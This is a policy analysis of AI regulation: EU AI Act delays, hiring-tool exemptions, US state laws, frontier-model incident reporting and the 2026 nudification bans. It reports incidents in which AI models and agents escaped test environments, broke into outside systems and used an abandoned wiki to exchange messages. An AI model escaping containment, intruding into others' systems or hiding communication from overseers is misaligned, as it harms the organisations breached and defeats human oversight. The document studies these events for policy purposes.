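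Late standards are a good reason to postpone accuracy tests and conformity checks, but a poor reason to postpone the other duties. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is helping to decide about them. The Act requires employers to tell them, but the legislators postponed that duty too. They could have let it start in 2026, and the public would have begun to learn where employers use these tools.

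### The AI literacy duty

The same law also weakened the duty to train staff, which needed no standard. The Commission wanted to remove this duty from companies altogether and have governments encourage training instead. Niestadt notes that the data protection authorities and a European doctors' association opposed changing the duty.

The final law is a compromise that keeps a weaker duty on companies, and the Commission has to publish practical examples of how to meet it. Companies will save less than they would have under the Commission's original plan. The Commission had estimated those savings at almost €223 million, more than its highest estimate of the savings from the postponement.

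The softer version of the duty took effect six days before national authorities gained powers to enforce the Act, so nobody will find out whether the stricter version would have worked. Legislators had no enforcement record to compare with what companies told them.

### A hiring tool launched in November 2027

Suppose a company sells a tool for ranking job applicants to one private employer on 15 November 2027, 17 days before the high-risk rules start. The grandfathering rule in Article 111(2), which Recital 39 explains, lets the company sell the same tool to 500 more employers in 2028 without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A competitor that launches on 10 December 2027 needs an assessment before its first sale.

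The exemption also covers employers who use the tool. The AI Act does not require an employer that buys it in 2029 to tell applicants about it, although data protection law may. Two people applying for similar jobs could therefore have different rights, depending on when each employer's tool was launched.

If the company updates its software every week, it will have released about 140 updates by August 2030, when systems intended for public authorities must comply. It is hard to say whether any of these updates will end the exemption earlier. Recital 39 contains two different tests, since the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but a "significant change" is required to end it. The binding article contains only the second test.

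A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt tool has never had a conformity assessment, so nobody can check what its provider planned for. The table therefore applies only the rest of the definition to four updates. The results are only plausible readings, because no court has ruled on such a case.

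| Update | Does it end the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Fixing a bug or translating the menus | No |
| Retraining the same model on recent applications | Unclear, because the method stays the same but the rankings change |
| Replacing the underlying language model | Probably, if accuracy or bias changes |
| Scoring video interviews as well as written applications | Almost certainly, because the tool does something new |

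Even if none of the 140 updates is significant alone, the tool sold in 2030 may have little in common with the one from 2027. American medical devices changed in a similar way when each new model only had to resemble the one before. To compare the first and latest versions of the tool, an authority would need records that the Act does not require the company to keep while the tool is exempt.

The exemption may also discourage improvements. If the company discovers that its tool ranks older applicants unfairly, a thorough redesign could bring the tool under the high-risk rules, while a small patch would not. Europe's old chemicals law similarly discouraged improvements by requiring tests for new substances but not for existing ones.

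Competition will limit the damage in some cases. A hiring tool built on a 2027 language model may look outdated by 2029, and customers will expect a better one. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, many exemptions will end within a year or two. If it doesn't, companies could keep their exemptions for as long as they sell the product. In November 2025, the Commission promised guidelines on substantial modification, which may affect more hiring tools than the delay from August 2026 to December 2027.

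### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado also postponed its rules, although it needed no new standards. Its AI Act of May 2024 started with procedural duties instead of a list of banned practices. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that helps decide about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Most companies using such systems would also have to run a risk-management programme, assess the systems' impact every year and inform the people affected.

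Colorado's duties for high-risk AI were to start on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before then. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025 and again at a special session in August, where they moved the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the yearly assessments, but keeps notices and gives people an explanation and a chance of human review after an unfavourable decision.

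Colorado's original 2024 law offered companies a defence if they followed a recognised framework, such as the one the US standards agency NIST had published in January 2023. The state's attorney general would have enforced the law, and companies didn't need a certificate. Colorado therefore had most of what the EU was waiting for from the start. The delay gave opponents time to change the law. Some of their objections were fair, since even the governor who signed it considered it too complex. But companies that had already set up compliance programmes had prepared for duties that no longer exist.

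South Korea kept its start date but postponed the penalties. Its AI Basic Act, which also has no list of bans, took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after it was promulgated. Companies must tell users about generative AI and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, including those used in hiring and lending. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000.

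The early date did not make everyone prepare. Shortly before the law took effect, a survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, found that only 2 per cent of about 100 AI start-ups had a plan for complying. But companies now have to work out what the duties mean for their products, and the ministry hears their questions while mistakes still carry little penalty. The drawback is that careful companies bear compliance costs during the grace period that careless ones avoid.

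The EU could have started the high-risk duties in August 2026 and postponed only the fines. Companies would have objected that customers and competitors could still sue them over requirements for which no standard existed. That risk is serious for accuracy tests but small for a duty to inform job applicants.

### What the extra time is being used for

Since the Commission proposed the delay, the committee has sent out its draft on risk management, and the Commission has released draft guidelines on classification. According to CADE, the Commission is also writing fallback guidelines in case the standards are not ready by the 2027 deadline.

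It is harder to credit the postponement for the first standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that public consultation on it was already under way when the committee met in Copenhagen on 18 to 21 November 2025. The Commission published its proposal to postpone the duties during that meeting. CEN and CENELEC had adopted their emergency measures a month earlier, when companies still faced duties from August 2026. They then aimed to have the standards by the end of 2026, but several have since slipped to April 2027. Technical problems may explain the delay, but the later deadline could also explain it.

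Lobbying has also continued. In March 2026 several business organisations asked the EU to regulate AI in already regulated products through the existing laws for those products. The final law did this for machinery. For other products, the Commission has until August 2027 to decide which of the AI Act's duties it can limit because another law offers equivalent protection. The pending medical device reform would remove more duties, and the Commission is reviewing all the EU's digital laws. Manufacturers therefore have several more chances to get their duties reduced before August 2028.

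Some critics think the EU changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the high-risk requirements excessive and argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. Consumer groups want the opposite outcome, but they too have reason to fear that the argument will start again before the new date.

For hiring tools and other listed uses, the standards matter more than the arguments in Brussels. A company that needs twelve months to apply a standard had to have it by 2 December 2026 to be ready on time. In late October, it could use only the standard on quality management.

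## What regulators learn from early duties on frontier AI developers

The duties for general-purpose AI models began on schedule, on 2 August 2025, partly because they did not depend on harmonised standards being ready. The AI Act lets developers use a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts drafted the code in about nine months, with comments from companies, campaigners and governments, and the Commission published it three weeks before the duties began.

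These duties are the closest the AI Act comes to starting with process instead of bans. They apply to a few companies. Those companies don't need a certificate to sell a model, but they must be able to explain it to the regulator.

### The argument for collecting evidence first

Politicians who call for "evidence-based" AI rules often want proof of harm before they restrict anything. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that this standard can lead governments to neglect some risks altogether. AI companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s delayed regulation by asking for more research.

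Casper and his co-authors conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find, study and debate the risks. They list 15 goals, including model registration, incident reports, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. Most of these are process duties that legislators can adopt without first deciding which models are dangerous, so uncertainty about the risks is a reason to adopt them early.

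California came to a similar view after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended public disclosure, outside assessments, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It noted that tobacco companies had known about the harm from smoking long before the public did.

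More data does not guarantee more action, though. The EU's files on chemicals did not clearly lead to more restrictions.

### What developers have to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation on matters such as how it trained and tested the model. It gives part of this information to companies that build products on the model. The AI Office gets the documentation only if it asks, so the duty does not necessarily inform the regulator.

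The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add others. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the developer must first notify the Commission of the model, then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

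Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, sets out what counts as a serious incident. The model must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers must report such incidents "without undue delay", a rule that sets no fixed deadline. The Code of Practice gives companies that sign it five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

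The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers, while a third, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework that describes which risks it would accept and what it would do about the others. It also writes a report on each model and gives both documents to the AI Office.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information.

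Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This grace period has an end date, and developers of the most capable models replace them often, so it matters less than the exemption for hiring tools.

### A year of duties without penalties

For the first year, the AI Office could ask developers for information but could not compel them to provide it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote in reply to a member of the European Parliament that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory only in August 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). When Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that worried European politicians, the EU's cybersecurity agency had to rely on the company's offer of access.

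The year did produce some useful preparation. Companies that had signed the Code were supposed to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, although outsiders cannot easily tell how many it received or what it did with them. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, eight months before it needed one for the best-known case.

Compliance was incomplete even with the simplest duty, publishing a summary of a model's training data. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that in September 2026 the Commission was still asking some developers why they had not published one. Some of these developers may have had only older models, which are exempt until 2027.

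The AI Office also remained small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had counted more than 40 people in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. All these counts suggest that around 40 people are responsible for assessing the world's most capable models.

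In May 2024 the Commission said the AI Office would employ more than 140 people. Two years later the office had barely passed that number, so the staffing figures do not show that the early duties led the EU to hire more people than it had planned.

Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed 38 additional posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described these employees as if they were about to start work. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

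### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use its powers in steps. It can first demand documents and answers. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

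The AI Office took the first step within a month. On 1 September the Commission said it had sent questions to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The requests to the most advanced developers covered security, outside testing and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission asked whether developers test their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

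This was a much faster start than most national authorities made with the bans, which had applied for six months longer. The duties helped, because the AI Office could ask companies about work they were already supposed to have done. But a single office in Brussels supervises these developers, whereas 27 governments had to appoint authorities for the bans. The AI Office might have enforced bans just as quickly if it alone had been responsible for them.

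### How regulators learned about the incidents of 2026

The first serious test of the duties on frontier AI developers came from incidents few legislators had imagined when they wrote the AI Act. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then announced that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Other cases became public over the following weeks.

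| Incident | How it came to light | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI told the Commission before disclosing its role | Yes |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Anthropic told the Commission, then the public | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents and an abandoned German wiki, which they used to exchange messages | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
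| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, an online software registry | Independent security researchers | No |
| Google's model and three companies | Google confirmed it when a newspaper asked | Unclear |

The Commission heard about the first two cases before the public did. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo reports an official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission bilaterally. This is modest evidence that the duties had created a working channel.

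The reporting channel failed in at least one other case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a report on RubyGems. The researchers who revealed the incident said OpenAI's agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. If OpenAI is right, the incident was probably too minor to report, but the AI Office should not have to learn about such a dispute from the press.

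The wiki case is more confusing. The Next Web wrote on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the deadline. OpenAI's managers had known about the wiki for weeks before the company commented publicly.

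Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face incident. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure failed. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it. The Commission's non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

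OpenAI also had reason to report because it had signed the Code. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the Code makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It adds that signatories must consider "near misses" when they reassess risks, but need not report each one. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss only months later, in an updated model report. A duty to report near misses promptly would work better, since a model that leaves its test environment without doing damage may still reveal a weakness in the developer's controls.

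### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts much of what happens before a product goes on sale. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

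The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. The text offers some support for this view. The article on systemic risk mentions risks from a model's development, and under Recital 115, developers should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". But a recital cannot override an exemption in the binding articles.

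Bot Mutiny also cites an unnamed official who described a narrower position, in which the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. This seems easier to defend, because once the model is inside someone else's computers, the developer can no longer argue that it was only doing research. The drawback is that regulators could act only after containment had failed.

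Whether the Act applies may depend on which model was responsible. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face case was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The Commission has a good argument for applying the Act to the model on sale, but a much weaker one for the internal model. If the weaker argument fails, companies could keep their most capable models outside the rules by using them only internally.

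In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and had demanded more, a step short of a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, as of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January.

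This is a normal pace for the Commission. The strictest duties for large online platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, less than four months later. It fined X in December 2025. On a similar timetable, the first fine for an AI developer would come in late 2028, although the companies might change their behaviour long before then.

### How American laws order the same duties

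The United States has no federal law that clearly requires AI developers to report safety incidents, so states have acted first. California's SB 53, which followed many expert recommendations, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

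SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries to the state of the risks from using their models internally, a subject the EU is still arguing about. But its definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known cases clearly met the definition.

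New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable event. The shorter deadline makes no difference for events outside that definition. Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

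Members of Congress have proposed a different order. The table's entries on federal proposals are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an overview by the news site Transformer.

| Law or proposal | Status | Order of duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Frameworks and incident reports first; yearly public summaries of incidents from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts January 2027 | Frameworks and incident reports together |
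| SB 315 (Illinois) | Starts January 2027 | Incident reports first; independent audits a year later |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies and liability for harm; most measures start after 18 months |

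From 2027, one California agency will publish a yearly anonymized summary of reported incidents, and another will advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The first summary may include very few incidents. Legislators could take that as proof that AI is safe, although the law's narrow definitions would explain it just as well.

Under Illinois's sequence, a developer has a year to follow its own framework before an outside auditor checks whether it did, so the auditor has a year of conduct to examine. The drawback is that nobody independent has to review the frameworks in 2027, when companies are forming their habits.

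The MONITOR Act would do the most to shift the burden of proof, much as approval does for high-risk medical devices. But it would need capable reviewers on its first day, or it could run into the same delays and exemptions. The SAFE AI Act's 18 months could allow time to hire reviewers, or could give opponents time to weaken the law.

American regulators can also use older laws. According to Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, the same month as the AI Office did. The commission had no AI-specific reporting duty to rely on.

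### Paperwork, and who checks it

Christoph warns that the EU's rules could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains little information about safety. In a related complaint, the Digital SME Alliance says that almost everything the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from the company responsible.

Regulators can reduce this problem by comparing OpenAI's account with that of Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. An outside organisation, METR, also investigated and published its findings, but the investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. The AI Office could order its own evaluation, which would be a better check than another round of questions but would require some of its 40 or so specialists.

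Verification matters most for incidents that nobody has reported. Members of the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help when employees know more than their company has disclosed.

### Companies that write their own rules

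Early process duties leave many decisions to the developers. Each company decides in its framework which risks are acceptable, and in September 2026 OpenAI published its own procedure for deciding when to report a model's unexpected behaviour. If regulators later turn common practice into law, the companies will have written much of that law. This is a known weakness of starting with broad principles and moving to detailed rules.

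The alternative in 2025 was for officials to write detailed rules about models they had hardly studied. Few would have thought to ask how developers keep an agent inside its test environment. A year later the AI Office had asked the leading companies that question, and it can now compare their answers. The developers' influence matters less if the regulator can tell which of them has better practices, and if Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice brings it closer scrutiny rather than an advantage.

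### Dangerous models that nobody can stop in time

The strongest objection to a reporting duty is that it does not stop anything. In the EU, a developer can release a model without approval, and the AI Office can restrict it only afterwards. Withdrawing a model from the market also achieves little if the company uses it internally. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggested that regulators could require limits on internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems.

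AI agents make this objection more serious because they act without waiting for a human. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective at managing the risks of such systems. They also point out that knowledge of the risks is scattered among the companies that build, adapt and use a model, so a report from one of them may be incomplete. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, helped to fund the research, but an argument for more active regulation does not obviously serve its interests.

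Supporters of process duties can reply that a ban would not have prevented the incidents either. No developer wanted its model to break into another company, and unauthorised hacking was already illegal. A rule against testing dangerous abilities would have stopped developers from discovering them. A specific duty to contain models during tests might have helped, and regulators are more likely to write a good one now that they have several failures to study.

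### Reports that arrive faster than staff can use them

Even honest reports are useful only if someone understands them in time. In the two-period example, permission with a data duty was worth +1 because the duty always revealed whether the activity was harmful. Suppose instead that the duty reveals this only with probability p, and that a regulator who still doesn't know bans the activity in period two. The total becomes −7 + 8p, which is better than a ban alone only if p is above 87.5 per cent.

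That condition is hard to meet. If a company notices 90 per cent of problems and reports 90 per cent of those, and the regulator understands 90 per cent of the reports in time, p is only about 73 per cent. Permission with data is then worth −1.2. The supervised trial at a tenth of the normal scale is still worth +4.2, because less goes wrong while the regulator is waiting for an answer. The case for limited releases gets stronger as reports become less reliable.

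The AI Office probably has enough staff to read the companies' replies. It sent questions to just over 30 companies and has 34 people in its compliance team, about one person per company. Judging whether a developer's answers about containment are true takes longer and requires rarer skills. The Commission was still assessing the replies about two months after the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public, and a leading developer can train or release a new model in that time.

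## How a list of banned AI practices is revised

Under the AI Act, only new legislation can add a ban to Article 5, but the European Commission can add a high-risk use to Annex III largely on its own. Even when regulators already understand a new danger, banning it is therefore likely to take longer than listing it as high-risk.

### Two routes for changing the Act

The European Commission changes Annex III by adopting a delegated act, which adjusts parts of a law under powers the legislators have given the Commission. According to the Commission's first review, a new use must fall within one of the eight areas the annex already covers, such as employment or law enforcement, and must pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission can also delete a use that no longer poses a high risk, provided this does not reduce overall protection.

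The Commission must consult national experts while it drafts the act. Under the European Union's amending Regulation, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three more. Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, so missing the vote has the same effect as voting against the objection. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time.

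To change Article 5 of the AI Act, the Commission must propose a bill, and Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text. By contrast, a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

| | High-risk uses (Annex III) | Bans (Article 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission bill |
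| Limits on content | Existing eight areas; risk at least equal to listed uses | No fixed areas, but a ban must respect fundamental rights |
| Time | Drafting, then normally three to six months for objections | No fixed limit; about 8 months for the 2026 amendments, 39 for the original Act |

There is a good constitutional reason for the difference. The EU treaties allow the Commission to change only "non-essential" parts of a law by delegated act. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on sea border patrols partly because they allowed officers to interfere with people's fundamental rights, a choice the Court reserved for legislators. A ban on an image generator restricts free expression and the freedom to run a business, and the legislators defended both restrictions in a recital of the 2026 Regulation. The disadvantage is that narrowing a ban that proves too broad takes as much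 effort as adding one.

For now, the Annex III route is not faster in practice. Because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, a use added to the annex in early 2026 would have brought no new duties before December 2027. The two newest bans were adopted through the route expected to be slower, yet they began a year earlier.

Delegated acts can't fill every gap in the list of high-risk uses. One member state asked the Commission whether chatbots that offer mental health support should count as high-risk. The Commission answered that most of them fit none of the listed uses and that it wanted more evidence before changing anything. If such a chatbot also falls outside the list's eight areas, the Commission can't add it by delegated act, and it doesn't have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

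### From public harm to a binding ban

The legislators have revised the list of bans once, by adding the 2026 bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The timeline is based on the Regulation, BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026; a company blog post relaying Politico's reporting), and The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

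| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | DeepNude, an app that "undresses" photographs of women, appears; its maker withdraws it within days |
| September 2023 | Schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain, discover that AI-made nude images of them are circulating |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to amend the AI Act, without a ban on such tools |
| Around New Year 2026 | Users of the social network X get its chatbot, Grok, to undress pictures of real people |
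| Mid-January 2026 | Members of the European Parliament call for a ban |
| Late March 2026 | Parliament includes the ban in its negotiating position |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a deal |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission reports that no existing ban covers these systems |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending Regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans begin to apply |

The EU took eleven months counting from the Grok scandal, more than three years from the case of the girls in Almendralejo, and almost seven and a half years from DeepNude.

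The Spanish case made headlines three months before the political deal on the original AI Act, so the negotiators had a chance to act on it, but they required labels on deepfakes rather than adding a ban. Viewers can learn from a label that an image is fake, but this does little to help a girl whose classmates are sharing it.

Negotiators agreed to fill a gap in the existing bans 13 days before the Commission found that the gap existed, so the annual review did not prompt the revision.

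The bill already under negotiation helped a great deal, mainly because Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission for a bill but cannot introduce one themselves, and the Commission was not keen. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* describes a written reply in which the Commission's Henna Virkkunen took the view that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were enough to ensure a degree of compliance.

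In January, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that this law applies only to services such as platforms and search engines, so it can miss stand-alone nudification apps. Virkkunen's argument was therefore stronger for the product that had caused the scandal than for the many small apps that had been doing the same thing for years.

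Because a bill was already under consideration, Parliament could add the ban as an amendment and insist on it in the talks. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews that people had perceived a gap in the law and saw the bill as a chance to address it.

A separate bill might have taken far longer. The EU took 28 months to adopt its regulation on cross-border data protection cases. If the Commission had proposed a separate ban in April 2026, negotiations had taken as long, and companies had then received four months' notice, the ban would have started in December 2028. But in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for medical devices about ten weeks after the Commission proposed doing so, because a deadline was approaching and hardly anyone objected. At that speed, a separate ban could have started in late 2026. Using the open bill may have saved two years or almost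 no time, depending on how much resistance a separate bill would have met.

Including the ban in the bill also tied it to disputes over other provisions. The Next Web reports that a negotiating session on 28 April collapsed after roughly twelve hours because of a dispute over AI in regulated products, which has nothing to do with intimate images. In the final vote, members of Parliament who wanted the ban but opposed delaying the high-risk rules had to accept or reject both together. The next harmful practice may become widespread when no suitable bill is open for amendment.

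### What the new text forbids

The ban on intimate images covers companies that supply AI systems intended to generate such images. It also covers companies that supply systems not intended for this, if the system's design, training or features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban applies to child sexual abuse material in the same two cases.

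Organisations that use a system break the ban only if their purpose is to generate forbidden material. The AI Act doesn't apply to purely personal use, so a pupil who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph falls under criminal law instead. An EU directive requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027.

The results in this table are plausible readings. No court has ruled on any such case.

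| Case | Company that supplies the system | Business that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| An app advertised for undressing photographs of other people | Illegal | Illegal if used for that purpose |
| A general image generator that produces such images on a simple request and has no filters | Illegal | Legal if used only for furniture advertisements |
| The same generator with strong filters, after a user finds a way round them and the company fixes the flaw | Probably legal | Illegal if used to create such images |
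| A tool that shows customers how clothes would look on them, without exposing intimate parts | Legal | Legal |

The first situation is fairly close to a bright-line ban, though details such as whether the person is identifiable and the picture is realistic still need checking. A picture with a credible face and body counts as realistic even if the background is absurd, but one with a cartoonish body does not. Users may brighten an existing intimate photograph but not make it more revealing. A company can offer an app that generates intimate images of consenting adults if it has a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

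The second situation involves an open-ended norm. According to a recital, safeguards are reasonable if they suit the specific system, and adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. But the binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" them, which sounds stricter. Suppose users make a million attempts to undress someone and the filters stop 99.9 per cent of them. The system would still produce a thousand fake nude images, and the law doesn't settle whether its safeguards would count as reliable.

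A company must take active steps to comply with such a norm. Before release, it has to test whether an outcome is reproducible. It needs a way for people to report misuse, and someone to act on the reports. It must keep comparing its filters with those of its competitors as the state of the art changes, and it would be wise to keep records in case an inspector asks for them. These are process duties, although the text calls the norm a prohibition.

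They are not data duties, because the company has to send its test results or misuse reports only if an authority asks for them.

Testing whether an AI system can generate child sexual abuse material is legally difficult, because if it can, the test produces material that is normally a crime to make. The ban exempts authorised testing only where national law provides a defence, so a developer may be allowed to run a test in one member state but not in another. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by the international network of hotlines for reporting such material, describes this defence as limited. For images of adults, developers can test with consenting volunteers.

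Companies that publish a model for anyone to download can't watch what users do with it. Under the recital, which measures are reasonable depends on how a company distributes its system. But with some open image models, a user can switch off the safety filter by changing one line of code. If this change does not count as a "significant technical modification", the model may be illegal even though its developer included a filter.

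The bans have again taken effect before the guidance on them is final. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines as the bans began, and that it runs until 8 January 2027. For at least five weeks, companies will therefore have to judge what is reasonable without final guidelines. This mainly affects developers of general image generators, since makers of dedicated nudification apps hardly need the guidelines.

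National authorities are the primary enforcers of the ban on nudification apps, though the AI Office would handle Grok because it is part of a very large platform (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of €35 million and 7 per cent of turnover, not the higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification app with a turnover of €1 million a year therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000, which may be less than its profit. The power to take the app off the market matters more, if the authority can find out who runs it.

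### The call for red lines on advanced AI

Some campaigners want governments to agree on worldwide bans for the most advanced AI. On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or allowing systems to copy themselves without human approval, but the call did not set the lines.

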